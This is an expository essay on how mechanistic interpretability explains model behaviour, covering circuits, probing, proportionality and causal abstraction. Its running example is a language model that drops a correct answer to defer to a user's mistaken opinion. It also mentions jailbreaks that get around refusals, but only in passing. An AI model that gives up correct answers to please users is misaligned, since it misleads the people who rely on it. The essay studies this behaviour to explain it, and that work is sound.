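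To remove the information properly, researchers can delete one direction after another until no simple probe does better than chance. Elazar's group used this approach, called amnesic probing. In one pretrained model, deleting a single direction had reduced accuracy by only 0.02%, but deleting all of them eliminated nearly all of it. In two pretrained models, the full deletion reduced accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while deleting equally many random directions reduced it by less than 3%. These are small models doing artificial tasks, and the method can't remove information that only a more complicated probe could detect.

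In the invented case, the fall from 50% to 48% suggests that the feature does little, but the information it carries could still matter. If the feature represents the user's opinion, the model might also represent that opinion elsewhere and use that copy. An explanation that mentions the feature would then fail, but one that mentions only the model's representation of the opinion could still be right. The researchers would have to remove every readable trace of the opinion to find out whether the model relies on it.

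Barez and colleagues point out that removing information tests whether the behaviour depends on it, while copying it in from another run tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the model uses them, and they can misrepresent it. For example, a feature that represents the user's preference for B would misrepresent it if it were active when the user had no such preference. On this definition, high probe accuracy alone can't show that a model represents a property, because it is evidence only for the first criterion.

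### Observation and intervention

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort interpretability claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder". It has three rungs: which things occur together, what happens if we change something, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from a lower rung can't support a claim on a higher one without further assumptions.

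Their example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If the activations in a layer predict refusal, researchers can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. They can't say that the layer computes it, because an earlier layer might affect both the activations and the refusal. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they can say that intervening on those activations changes refusal under the conditions they tested. This doesn't show that they have found the only mechanism, or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

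The third rung concerns single cases. Suppose a jailbreak worked on one prompt, and researchers want to know which change to the activations would have made the model refuse. Such questions are very hard in medicine, because a doctor can't treat a patient and also see what would have happened without treatment. They are easier to answer for a network, because researchers can run the same prompt again with one thing changed. Joshi and colleagues insist that researchers must also say what stays fixed. If later heads can compensate for a missing head, the answer depends on whether the researchers let them.

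Joshi and colleagues also checked whether the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers matched the evidence. About half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. For instance, some papers found only that a probe could read a concept, but used verbs that suggest a causal role. This was a pilot study, and its results depend on how verbs like "encodes" are interpreted. Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the field's unsettled vocabulary and don't conclude that the findings are unreliable.

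For the invented feature, the correlation of 0.8 is on the first rung and the fall to 48% is on the second. If removing the feature had cut deference to 5%, the researchers would have had good evidence that it was one of the causes, but they would still have needed to work out which other parts to mention.

### Removing what isn't needed

In *Depth* (2008), the philosopher Michael Strevens proposed a procedure for deciding what belongs in an explanation. It starts with true statements about an event's causes that together entail that the event happened. The derivation has to follow the causal process, so nobody can explain a cause by deriving it from its effect. The explainer then removes one statement at a time, putting it back only if the rest no longer entail the event. When no more can be removed, the remaining statements describe the factors that made a difference.

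For Llama's wrong answer, the procedure could start with statements describing every weight and activation in the run. It could then remove most of them, such as those about the activity of heads that track punctuation, as long as the remaining statements still imply that the model outputs "hydrogen". Strevens's second step makes the remaining statements more abstract, which affects how much detail the explanation gives but not which parts it includes.

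Removing a statement about a head from an explanation differs in practice from removing the head from the network. Without the statement, the head could be doing anything, so the rest of the explanation has to work whatever the head does. In an experiment, the head's output has to be set to a particular value. Later parts of the network may rely on the head's usual level of activity, which an average preserves and zero, the obvious choice, does not. Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they used zero.

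Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, come closer to what Strevens had in mind. They require a circuit to give nearly the same output as the whole network for every value that the removed parts could take across a continuous range of inputs, and use software that can prove this. In their tests on image classifiers, circuits found by checking a sample of inputs could fail after a tiny change. A stricter standard also rules out some circuits that pass a looser one, so the smallest acceptable circuit stays the same size or grows.

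### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by three criteria that later work on circuits often uses. As before, M is the whole model, C is the circuit and F measures average performance, which in their task is how much higher the right name scores than the wrong one. C \ K is the circuit without the parts in K.

1. The circuit is faithful if |F(M) − F(C)| is small, so that it does about as well alone as the whole model does.
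2. It is complete if |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every set K of parts in the circuit. The circuit and the model should still do equally well after losing the same parts.
3. It is minimal if, for every part v in the circuit, there is some set K of other parts in it for which

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

is large. In words, removing v has to make a big difference, at least once the parts in K are gone.

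For most heads, Wang and colleagues let K be the other heads of the same type. Every head in the circuit passed, but some barely did, with an effect of about 1% of the original lead. The researcher has to decide whether 1% is enough. Strevens doesn't need such a threshold when he explains a single event, because the remaining statements either entail the event or don't. Explaining an average lead or a deference rate requires a tolerance, and a looser tolerance usually gives a smaller circuit.

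### A part with a backup

The criteria can conflict. Suppose a model defers if part A works and at least one of parts B and C works, written as "A and (B or C)". A could be a head that picks up the user's opinion, and B and C could be two heads that can each pass it on to the last position. Let F be 1 if the model defers and 0 otherwise.

A and B together are enough to produce the behaviour, but not if either is removed. The same is true of A and C. The sets {A, B} and {A, C} are therefore both minimal, and they are the same size, so minimality gives no reason to choose one over the other.

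The circuit {A, B} fails the completeness criterion when K = {B}. Removing B leaves the circuit with only A, so F is 0, while the whole model still has A and C, so F is 1. This is the largest possible difference. Only {A, B, C} is complete, yet Strevens's procedure would remove B or C from it.

The set {A, B, C} does pass Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion. Removing B from the full set makes no difference, but once C has been removed (K = {C}), removing B takes F from 1 to 0. They designed the criterion this way so that a circuit could include its backup heads and still count as minimal. The word "minimal" therefore covers both Strevens's test of whether an explanation could do without a part and Wang and colleagues' test of whether the part matters in any situation.

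Which standard is better depends on what is being explained. If C does nothing as long as B works, it played no role in the model's answer, and an explanation of that answer should leave it out. Strevens's account excludes C because its statements have to describe causes that were actually at work. But an explanation of why the model still defers after researchers remove B has to include C.

If B and C instead both pass on the opinion every time, choosing {A, B} over {A, C} would be arbitrary. Strevens counts something as a difference-maker if it appears in at least one of the pared-down derivations, so B and C are both difference-makers.

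Either way, removing parts one at a time can mislead. Removing B alone or C alone has no effect, so a researcher who ran only these two experiments might conclude that the model needs neither.

A safer method is to list every minimal set. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) do this for image classifiers, with human concepts as the parts. For a given image, they find every minimal set of concepts that is enough to keep the model's classification, and every minimal set whose removal would change it. For some pictures of ships, "harbour" alone was enough. Other pictures with the same classification had different minimal sets, so the researchers report how often each set occurs.

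In the example with A, B and C, the minimal sets that keep the behaviour are {A, B} and {A, C}, and the minimal sets whose removal stops it are {A} and {B, C}. Anyone who wants the model to stop deferring needs the second list, because they must disable either A or both B and C. Each list includes all three parts, so neither omits the backup. However, the lists can be very long. Méloux and colleagues found 85 working circuits in a network with only six hidden neurons, though not all of those were minimal.

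### The smallest set

A set of parts from which nothing can be removed isn't always the smallest set that works. Hadad and colleagues show this with a toy network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. The network adds up the outputs of six parts and answers 1 if the total is odd and 0 if it is even. Part 1 outputs x₂. Parts 2 and 3 both output x₁. Part 4 outputs 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. There are two more parts, and with all six running, the network's answer is always x₂.

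Parts 2 and 4 together always give x₂. For example, if x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, both parts output 1, so the total is even and the answer is 0. Neither part can do this alone, so neither can be removed from {2, 4}. But {1} is a smaller set that also works, because part 1 gives x₂ by itself.

The set {1, 2, 3} also gives x₂, but it isn't minimal. Parts 2 and 3 always cancel out, so they can be removed together. Removing parts one at a time would miss this, because the set stops giving x₂ when any single part is removed.

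This can't happen if adding parts to a working circuit never stops it from working, because then a set that fails can't contain a smaller set that succeeds. Language models don't always meet this condition. Suppose we accept a circuit for the indirect-object task if its average lead is within 0.2 of the whole model's. Wang and colleagues' smaller circuit passes, with a gap of less than 0.1. Adding the remaining heads of their full circuit widens the gap to 0.46, so the larger circuit fails. Some of the added heads make the right answer less likely.

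Finding the smallest set can also take far too long. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, study the related problem of finding the parts of an input that are enough to determine a model's prediction. Earlier researchers had proved that finding the smallest such set is NP-hard even for decision trees, which are simple models, and harder still for neural networks. NP-hard means, roughly, that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows.

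Bassan and colleagues show that it can be much easier to find a set from which nothing can be removed when the set has to explain predictions across a whole dataset than when it has to explain only one. Fixing one more part of the input can make a single prediction less stable, but it can't reduce stability averaged over the dataset. This is mildly encouraging for explaining evaluation scores, but the result is about parts of the input, and heads inside a network may behave differently.

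### What counts as one part

Researchers have to decide what counts as a part before they can look for a minimal set of parts. Hadad and colleagues note that a circuit's units, which could be neurons or whole attention heads, depend on the network's design and the level of detail the user chooses.

The choice of unit affects how small a circuit looks. The indirect-object circuit has 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, or 18%. When Wang and colleagues counted each head separately at each token position, the same circuit was only 1.1% of the model.

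Researchers also can't compare explanations at different levels of detail by counting their parts, because the explanation with the fewest parts treats the entire model as one part. That explanation is faithful, complete and minimal (removing its only part removes the behaviour), but it doesn't show how the model produces the behaviour. Correlation is an inadequate test for the same reason, since a variable defined as "the model defers" correlates perfectly with deference without explaining it.

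Hu and colleagues warn against fixing the level in advance and suggest checking any choice of unit against neighbouring levels. If researchers find a neuron that responds to some property, they should ask whether the other neurons in the population also carry information about that property. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, neuroscientists could still decode what an animal's task required after excluding the neurons that responded selectively to it. If researchers find a pattern across a population, they should ask whether a few neurons would be enough to explain the behaviour.

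These checks can show that an explanation has missed something at another level. They are less helpful for choosing between explanations at two levels when both work. For example, researchers could describe Llama's ten most influential opinion heads one by one, or treat them as a single part that carries the user's opinion to the last position. If every head is needed, both descriptions pass the test of minimality. If the heads also become active together when the model defers, both pass the test of correlation, so neither test gives a reason to prefer one description to the other.

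## How coarse should an explanation be?

We can describe the same piece of the network finely, as ten opinion heads, or coarsely, as one part made up of ten heads. Choosing between these descriptions is different from choosing between parts. *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) illustrates the difference with a car crash. The road was wet and the driver was angry, and either could have been true without the other, so blaming the road and blaming the driver pick out different causes. But "the car was doing 50 miles an hour" and "the car was doing more than 30" describe the same cause at two levels of detail.

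If the car would have crashed at any speed above 30, the coarser description seems better. Proportionality is an attempt to say why.

### Yablo's pigeon

The philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed the idea in "Mental Causation" (1992). Philosophers had worried that if a brain state is enough to produce an action, a mental state plays no part in causing it. In Yablo's example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and nothing else sees a scarlet target and pecks.

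In Yablo's example, a pigeon trained to peck only at red things pecked at a scarlet target. The scarlet colour was enough to make it peck, but "it pecked because the target was scarlet" suggests that the shade mattered, when a crimson target would have had the same effect. "It pecked because the target was coloured" is too general, because a green target would have had no effect. "It pecked because the target was red" gives just the detail that made a difference. Yablo thought that a mental state might be related to a brain state as red is to scarlet, in which case the mental state could sometimes fit better than the brain state as the cause of behaviour.

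James Woodward, a philosopher of science, restated the idea in terms of interventions. On his account, X causes Y if, in at least some circumstances, an intervention that changes X would thereby change Y. A description of the cause is proportional to the effect if it comes close to meeting two conditions:

1. It conveys accurate information about when the effect would have been different.
2. It doesn't distinguish between states of the cause that all have the same effect.

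Describing the cause as "scarlet or not scarlet" fails the first condition, because "not scarlet" includes crimson, and the pigeon would still have pecked at crimson. A list of every shade meets the first condition but fails the second, because changing scarlet to crimson makes no difference to the pecking. "Red or not red" meets both, because the pigeon pecks at any shade of red and at no other colour.

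### Four patterns in the deferring model

Suppose that whenever a user gives an opinion, Llama's opinion heads show one of four patterns of activity, m1, m2, m3 or m4. Each pattern occurs on 100 of 400 test prompts. The model defers on all 200 prompts with m1 or m2, and on none of the others. On the helium question the pattern was m1, and the model answered "hydrogen".

The explanation "m1 occurred" is too fine, although it is true and m1 was enough to produce the answer. The model also deferred on 100 of the 300 prompts without m1, and it would still answer "hydrogen" to the helium question if researchers replaced m1 with m2. A developer who knew only about m1 might expect blocking m1 to stop the deference.

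"Some pattern occurred" is too coarse. It is true on all 400 prompts, and on half of them the model kept its answer.

The explanation "m1 or m2 occurred" is proportional because it is true on exactly the 200 prompts where the model deferred, and replacing either pattern with m3 or m4 would change the answer.

It is still only a list, though, and it would explain more if m1 and m2 had something in common that m3 and m4 lacked. As before, let Δ be the right answer's lead on the plain question and u the amount by which the opinion heads cut it, and suppose that Δ is 3 on every prompt. If u is 4 in m1, 6 in m2, 1 in m3 and 2 in m4, then "u was greater than 3" picks out the same 200 prompts as the list. Unlike the list, it also applies to new cases. A pattern nobody has seen yet, with u = 5, should make the model defer, and so should m3 if researchers amplify it enough.

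Δ varies across real questions, and the right grain varies with it. If Δ is 5, m1 is no longer enough to make the model defer, and "m2 occurred" becomes the proportional description. An explanation of the whole test therefore has to include the model's confidence, for example that the model defers when u is greater than Δ. The right grain also depends on the effect being explained. If researchers wanted to explain how strongly the model preferred "hydrogen", the difference between m1 and m2 would matter.

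### Franklin-Hall's objection

Franklin-Hall doesn't think proportionality can justify preferring "red" to "scarlet". In Woodward's account, every cause needs at least one other value it could have had, and he puts almost no limits on what that value can be. "Scarlet rather than not scarlet" fails his conditions, but "scarlet rather than cyan" meets them. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so each value goes with exactly one outcome, just as it does for "red rather than not red", and proportionality gives no reason to prefer either description. A fine-grained pair like this is always available, because one can contrast the exact state that occurred with any exact state that would have changed the outcome.

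Activation patching has this form. If a researcher replaces m1 with m3, the answer changes from "hydrogen" to "helium", and "m1 rather than m3" meets both of Woodward's conditions. But the experiment gives no information about m2. Chen and colleagues' patches also compared one exact state with another, so a successful patch couldn't show how coarsely to describe what it had changed. Their tests with differently worded opinions are better evidence about that.

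A natural objection to "scarlet rather than cyan" is that it leaves out too many possibilities, since the pigeon could also have seen crimson, green or purple. Franklin-Hall considers adding an exhaustivity requirement, which says that the description should cover all the ways the effect might or might not have come about. "Red rather than not red" is then the better description, because it covers every colour.

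But suppose this pigeon would also have pecked if someone had given it food, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its cerebellum. The most exhaustive explanation is then that there was a red target or food or tickling or stimulation. This also meets Woodward's conditions, so it should be better than "red", although it no longer specifies what happened. Scientists don't give explanations like this. If they did, ecologists would explain a fall in the number of rabbits by citing more foxes or a flood or hunters or rabbit flu or an earthquake that collapsed the burrows, even when they knew the cause was more foxes.

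Stability, which Woodward also values, might stop us from preferring longer and longer lists. A causal relationship is more stable if it depends on fewer background conditions. Red makes the pigeon peck only if there is enough light and the path from its eyes to its brain is intact. The causes on the long list depend on those conditions and more, such as moving air to carry the smell of food. "Red" is therefore more stable, and the best explanation might be a compromise between stability and exhaustivity.

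Franklin-Hall replies that the background conditions can become part of the cause. The list would then begin "a red target in good light seen by a pigeon with working eyes, or food in moving air". The complete list is as exhaustive and as stable as possible, so no compromise is necessary. However, it amounts to the claim that the pigeon was in one of the situations in which it would peck. She compares this to Molière's joke about explaining opium's effect by its power to cause sleep.

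The equivalent for Llama would be "the activations at layer 12 were in one of the states that lead to deferring". This is true, covers every prompt and needs no background conditions, but it is useless. The explanation "u was greater than Δ" goes partway towards this, because it makes the model's confidence part of the cause. It is still informative as long as researchers can measure u and Δ without first checking whether the model deferred.

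### Limits on the variables

The objection depends on variables that no scientist would use, so one remedy is to exclude them. Franklin-Hall agrees that some limit is necessary but isn't satisfied with the existing proposals. Philosophers could require causes to be "natural" properties, in a sense that David Lewis developed. But if they identify these properties by looking at what scientists cite, they are only copying the scientists' choices.

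John Campbell prefers variables that people can control. It is easier to change someone's behaviour by talking to them than by rearranging their neurons, so psychology would often be the right level for explaining what people do. Franklin-Hall objects that the right level would then depend on the tools people happen to have. This difficulty already arises for language models, because a chatbot's users can change only the prompt, while someone with the weights can set any activation to any value. Campbell's rule would give these two people different explanations of the same answer, and for the person with the weights it would exclude almost no variables.

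Lemeire and Buijsman (2025), in *Defining and Evaluating the Degrees of Abstraction in Explanations with Kolmogorov Complexity*, discuss two later replies. Woodward argued in 2021 that, other things being equal, an explanation is better if it more fully represents how the effect depends on the cause. With food and tickling held constant, "red" does this better than "scarlet". Thomas Blanchard recommended the most abstract variable that doesn't sacrifice specificity. "Something stimulating" is more abstract than "red" but not specific enough, because it includes food and tickling, which make no difference once there is a red target.

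Lemeire and Buijsman test Blanchard's rule on the example of a pigeon that pecks at red targets and at yellow ones. They argue that, if "redow" means "red or yellow", his rule favours "it pecked because the target was redow", when it seems better to keep red and yellow as separate explanations. Yet if a pigeon pecks at all bright colours, "bright" seems better than "bright red or bright orange or bright yellow". Both words replace a list of colours, so something else must distinguish them.

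Their suggestion is that the difference lies in Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. A random string of 1,000 bits needs a program of about 1,000 bits, since the program has to spell the string out. A string that repeats 0001 250 times needs a much shorter one. For a set S, the complexity K(S) is the length of the shortest program that can check whether something belongs to S. The set is decomposable if it can be split into two smaller sets, S₁ and S₂, such that

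K(S) = K(S₁) + K(S₂ | S₁),

ignoring a constant. The last term is the length of the program for S₂ when the program for S₁ is already available.

"Redow" is decomposable, because a program that recognises redow things needs separate tests for red and yellow anyway. "Bright" isn't, because brightness is a single number in a standard system for describing colours, and splitting the bright things into two groups would take an extra test. The best explanation of a particular case uses the largest non-decomposable set that contains the case and includes only cases with the same outcome. For a scarlet target, this is the set of red things. It excludes food and tickling, because adding them would make the set decomposable.

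This defines exactly what it means for m1 and m2 to share a describable property. Suppose recognising each pattern takes a 40-bit program, and no program shorter than 80 bits recognises both. Then "m1 or m2" is decomposable, and the explanation of the helium answer should mention only m1. But if a 15-bit test for "u is greater than 3" recognises both patterns, and separating them takes more than 15 bits, the broader description is better.

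So when the patterns have nothing in common, this account conflicts with Woodward's conditions, under which "m1 or m2" is still preferable. The narrower explanation may be enough for someone who only wants to know what happened on the helium question, but not for someone who wants to prevent deference.

Lemeire and Buijsman acknowledge that no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and that its value can vary by up to a constant between programming languages. They use it to compare descriptions rather than to find the shortest one. The constant may be a serious problem for descriptions as short as these, because in a language with a built-in test for redow, a program that recognises redow could be as short as one that recognises red.

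They also accept that the answer depends on which features are available. If red targets, food and tickling all stimulated the same part of the pigeon's brain, "something stimulating" could be a good explanation for someone measuring the brain. Llama may be a real example. Mostly the same early heads mattered whether the user named the wrong option or only described it, so researchers who look inside the model have a reason to treat the two prompts as having one cause. They have less reason to include the prompt "Are you sure?", because fewer of its heads matched.

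### More detail in one half, less in the other

Bradley (2020), in *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, thinks philosophers disagree about detail because they have not separated two parts of an explanation. The base describes the particular circumstances, and the link is a generalisation that connects them to the outcome. He thinks adding information always improves an explanation, which means putting more detail in the base but less in the "if" part of the link.

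He borrows an example in which Bob coughs during a concert and annoys the conductor. As the base of the explanation, "Bob coughed" is more informative than "someone coughed", because the first implies the second. As the link, "if someone coughs, the conductor gets annoyed" is more informative than "if Bob coughs, the conductor gets annoyed", because it covers everyone. The best explanation therefore combines the detailed base with the general link.

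Likewise, the pigeon pecked because the target was scarlet, scarlet is a shade of red, and the pigeon pecks at anything red. For the helium question, the base would be that m1 occurred, and the link would be that the model defers if m1 or m2 occurs. This explanation includes both what happened and what else would have had the same effect, so we don't have to choose between "m1" and "m1 or m2".

It also gives Bradley a reply to Franklin-Hall. She objects that long lists don't specify what brought about the effect. On his view the base specifies that, so the link can contain long lists. Suppose someone explains why a man didn't get pregnant by saying that men and people on birth control pills don't get pregnant. Mentioning the pills sounds irrelevant because everyone already knows that men don't get pregnant, but Bradley argues that it would give useful extra information to an alien learning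 about human pregnancy.

He is more critical of links like the one in Molière's joke. "Things with the power to cause sleep cause sleep" would be true whatever the world was like, so it isn't informative. The fourth explanation of the deferring model is that it has a disposition to defer, but if that disposition is only a tendency to defer, it can't explain why Claude Sonnet 5 switched to the user's answer so often. Shapira and colleagues' version, that models revise their answers too readily in response to anything in the prompt, is more informative. It predicts that models should also follow a faulty tool, which could have turned out to be false.

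The main drawback of Bradley's view is that it implies the base should include everything. He accepts that an explanation of Socrates's death improves as it goes from poison to hemlock, to the chemical in hemlock that paralyses muscles, and to fundamental physics. He thinks it would even help to add which hand held the cup, because someone might believe in a god who saves right-handed drinkers. For Llama, the base would include every activation in the run. Bradley can reply that people have limited time and interest, so the explanations they give each other should be much shorter. But then how much detail to give is a practical question, which his account of what makes explanations objectively better doesn't answer.

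### What the listener already knows

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, model an explanation as a message from a speaker to a listener who has a decision to make and isn't sure how the relevant causes work. The message rules out some of the possibilities. They measure how good the explanation is by how much it increases the reward the listener can expect.

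In one example, a thatched house burns down during a drought, and Bob, who lives nearby under a thatched roof, asks why. He considers four possibilities equally likely: that thatch alone causes fires, that drought alone does, that it takes both, or that either is enough. In fact it takes both. "Because the roof was thatched" and "because there was a drought" each rule out one of the four possibilities, so they are equally informative. But the answer about thatch is more useful to Bob, because he is deciding whether to replace his roof.

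The same method can be applied to the four patterns. Suppose a developer knows that m1 occurred and made the model defer, but thinks there is only a 50% chance that m2 has the same effect. She can block m1 alone or block both, and the payoffs are as follows:

| | m2 leads to deferring | m2 doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Block m1 only | 5 | 10 |
| Block both | 10 | 4 |

Blocking both is worth less if m2 is harmless, because the model might need m2 for something else. Without an explanation, blocking m1 alone is worth 7.5 on average and blocking both is worth 7, so she blocks only m1. m2 does lead to deferring, so she gets 5. If someone tells her that either pattern makes the model defer, she blocks both and gets 10, so the explanation is worth 10 − 5 = 5. The explanation "because m1 occurred" is worth nothing to her, since she already knew it.

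That answer could be harmful for another developer. Harding and colleagues also model listeners who consider why the speaker chose a particular message. In their example, Bob is late to meet Charlie and forgot Charlie's birthday the week before. If Bob asks why Charlie is cross and hears "because you were late", he can infer that the birthday isn't the problem. Similarly, a developer who had planned to block both patterns might hear "because m1 occurred", conclude that m2 was harmless and leave it unblocked. This kind of inference may be why "scarlet" seems misleading even though it is true.

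The right level of detail therefore depends on what the listener already knows. An engineer who knows that the model defers whenever u is greater than Δ doesn't need the rule repeated, but may want to know which pattern occurred. In Bradley's terms, this engineer is missing the base, and the first developer was missing the link.

Michael Strevens would say that this confuses explanation with communication. He compares the conventions of communication to the atmosphere, which astronomers should study only to see the stars more clearly. Harding and colleagues accept that the best explanation for a listener with unusual beliefs or aims may lack some of the usual virtues. But in their account, the causes don't depend on the listener. A message counts as an explanation only if it cites actual causes, and whether m2 makes the model defer is a fact about the network. The listener's knowledge and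 aims determine which causes are worth mentioning.

### Applying the three tests to the deferring model

The table gives the likely results of testing the four explanations of Llama's wrong answer for correlation, minimality and proportionality. Some are guesses. Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which the model had switched, so their sample can't show what differs when the model resists.

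| Explanation | Correlation | Minimality | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activations at layer 12 | No estimate possible, since each list occurs only once | Fails, because many of the numbers don't matter | Too fine |
| The circuit | Opinion heads probably pass; answer retrieval heads probably fail | Both groups probably pass | May fit Llama, but too fine for models in general |
| A representation of the user's opinion | Passes between prompts with and without an opinion, but may fail between questions | Passes as a single part | Too coarse unless it includes the strength of the effect |
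| A disposition to defer | Fails within one model, but may pass between models | Passes as a single part | Too coarse for one answer, but may fit a comparison of models |

Correlation and minimality lead to different conclusions about whether to include the answer retrieval heads, which the model presumably needs whether or not it defers. A comparison between questions can leave them out, but a description of the whole computation has to include them.

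The representation of the user's opinion passes the minimality test, but it may be too coarse to be proportional. If the model also represents the opinion on questions where it keeps its own answer, then "the model represented the user's opinion" has the same fault as "some pattern occurred". To predict which prompts will make the model defer, an evaluator would also need u and Δ.

Proportionality can't settle whether the circuit or the disposition better explains the model's overall deference rate. Franklin-Hall points out that Woodward's criterion compares coarser and finer descriptions of a single cause. A circuit describes the steps between cause and effect, as an account of a car's engine describes what happens between pressing the pedal and speeding up. She argues that on Woodward's broader account of explanation, the version with the steps is always better, because it answers more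 questions about what would have happened if things had been different, such as what the car would do if part of the engine failed.

That is a good reason for a developer who wants to repair Llama to prefer the circuit. But a company choosing between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 for work in which users are often mistaken needs to know how readily each model gives up a correct answer, and whether a faulty tool has the same effect as a mistaken user. The company could learn both from an informative account of each model's disposition, without a description of a circuit.

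## How can a higher-level explanation be tested against the network?

An explanation can contain the right amount of detail and still be false. "The model defers when u is greater than Δ" is a small algorithm, but a network could give the same answers using a different one. Researchers can test whether the network implements the proposed algorithm by making matching changes to both and comparing the outputs, as Méloux and colleagues did with their tiny XOR networks. Causal abstraction, the theory behind such tests, defines what counts as a matching change.

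### Swapping one value in a sum

Suppose that a network correctly adds three numbers, a, b and c, and that someone thinks it adds a and b first. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) uses three-number addition as its example. The proposed algorithm, called the high-level model, has one intermediate variable, S:

S = a + b

output = S + c

The low-level model is the network itself, and its variables are activations.

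An interchange intervention gives a variable the value it would have had on a different input. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the algorithm computes S = 3 and outputs 6. On a second input, (4, 5, 6), S would be 9. If we put this 9 into the run on (1, 2, 3), the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12.

Researchers then do the same to the network by activation patching. They copy activations from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3) at the place where they think the network stores S. If the network outputs 12, the explanation passes the test. An output of 6 would suggest that the network doesn't use whatever is in that place, and 15 would suggest that the place already holds the full sum.

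Passing one such test is weak evidence, though. A network that stored b + c in that place would also output 12, because 1 + (5 + 6) = 12. Changing the second input to (4, 6, 10) distinguishes the two hypotheses, because swapping a + b then gives 10 + 3 = 13 and swapping b + c gives 1 + 16 = 17. Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and compare rival algorithms. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) does this with a version of GPT-2 small trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10, with a separate hypothesis for each pair that the model might add first.

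### The condition that links the levels

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the general condition. Let L be the low-level model and H the high-level one. A map τ translates states of L into states of H, and a second map ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. Then H is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

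τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i)).

To test a higher-level algorithm as an explanation of the network, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result into the algorithm's terms. We then translate the same intervention into those terms and run the algorithm with it. The two results must match for the explanation to hold.

The map τ usually discards detail. The network's activations may differ between a = 4, b = 5 and a = 3, b = 6, but τ maps both to S = 9. If the difference doesn't affect the output, the high-level model meets Woodward's demand that a description ignore distinctions that make no difference.

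The simplest maps give each high-level variable its own group of neurons, but networks often spread a variable over neurons that also carry other things. Imagine two neurons with activations

n₁ = 2S − c and n₂ = S + 2c,

and a later layer that computes (n₁ + 3n₂)/5, which equals S + c. On (1, 2, 3) the neurons have the values 3 and 9, and on (4, 5, 6) they have the values 12 and 21. Copying n₁ across gives an output of 7.8, and copying n₂ gives 13.2. Neither neuron holds S. But S can be worked out from both, as (2n₁ + n₂)/5, and so can c, as (2n₂ − n₁)/5. If we replace S with 9, keep c at 3 and convert back, both neurons get the value 15, and the output is 12.

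*Bucketing the Good Apples*, a 2026 paper on diagnosing and improving causal abstraction, describes the general procedure. Researchers rotate the activations of both runs onto new axes, swap the part that corresponds to the variable, and rotate back. Nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so researchers keep the network's weights fixed and train the rotation until the swaps produce the outputs the algorithm predicts. This method, distributed alignment search, comes from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023).

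### Scoring an algorithm

Real networks rarely pass every test, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

Interchange intervention accuracy can be much lower than accuracy on the task. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that is right on all four of its possible inputs, so a behavioural evaluation would give it 100%. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables, and there are 16 ordered pairs of inputs for each, which makes 32 tests. The network fails 6 of them, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 26/32, or 81.25%.

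In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the test to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They told it to answer "yes" only if a price fell between two limits, and it was right 85% of the time. They then compared four algorithms that would each solve the task perfectly, so correct answers alone couldn't show which one Alpaca used.

One algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower limit, then combines the result with the upper limit. If the limits are $3 and $8 and the price is $5, the answer is "yes". Replacing the result of the lower-limit check with the result from a run where the price is $1 should change the answer to "no". This algorithm reached an accuracy of 0.90, and a version with a separate variable for each limit reached 0.86. An algorithm that measures the distance from the midpoint of the range reached 0.70, and one that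 stores the whole range as a single variable reached 0.72.

As a baseline, the two algorithms that check limits scored about 0.50 with random rotations instead of trained ones, and the other two scored about 0.60. The losing algorithms were therefore only about 0.1 above this baseline. All four figures are also the best that Wu and colleagues found among the layers and token positions they searched.

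Their checks on new prompts are more persuasive. They trained a rotation with one price range and tested it on another, where it scored 0.95. A rotation still scored 0.83 when they put irrelevant text before the instructions, or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". On 1,000 questions that Alpaca had answered wrongly, the score was still 0.71, which suggests that the model was using much the same method and narrowly missing the right answer.

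More recently, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used interchange interventions to argue that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts with ordinary base-10 addition.

### What the relation does for explanation

Philosophers have long disagreed about what it takes for a physical system to carry out an algorithm. An early view required only a mapping under which changes in the system's states mirror steps of the algorithm. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that this view makes claims about computation trivial, because such mappings are too easy to find.

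Geiger and colleagues propose that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of it, possibly after a change of variables like the rotation above. The mapping between the two has to hold both when the system runs normally and when someone intervenes on it. They claim this helps explain the system because it shows, in terms people understand, which parts to change and what will happen as a result. Someone who knows where a network stores S can predict what it would have answered if a + b had been 9.

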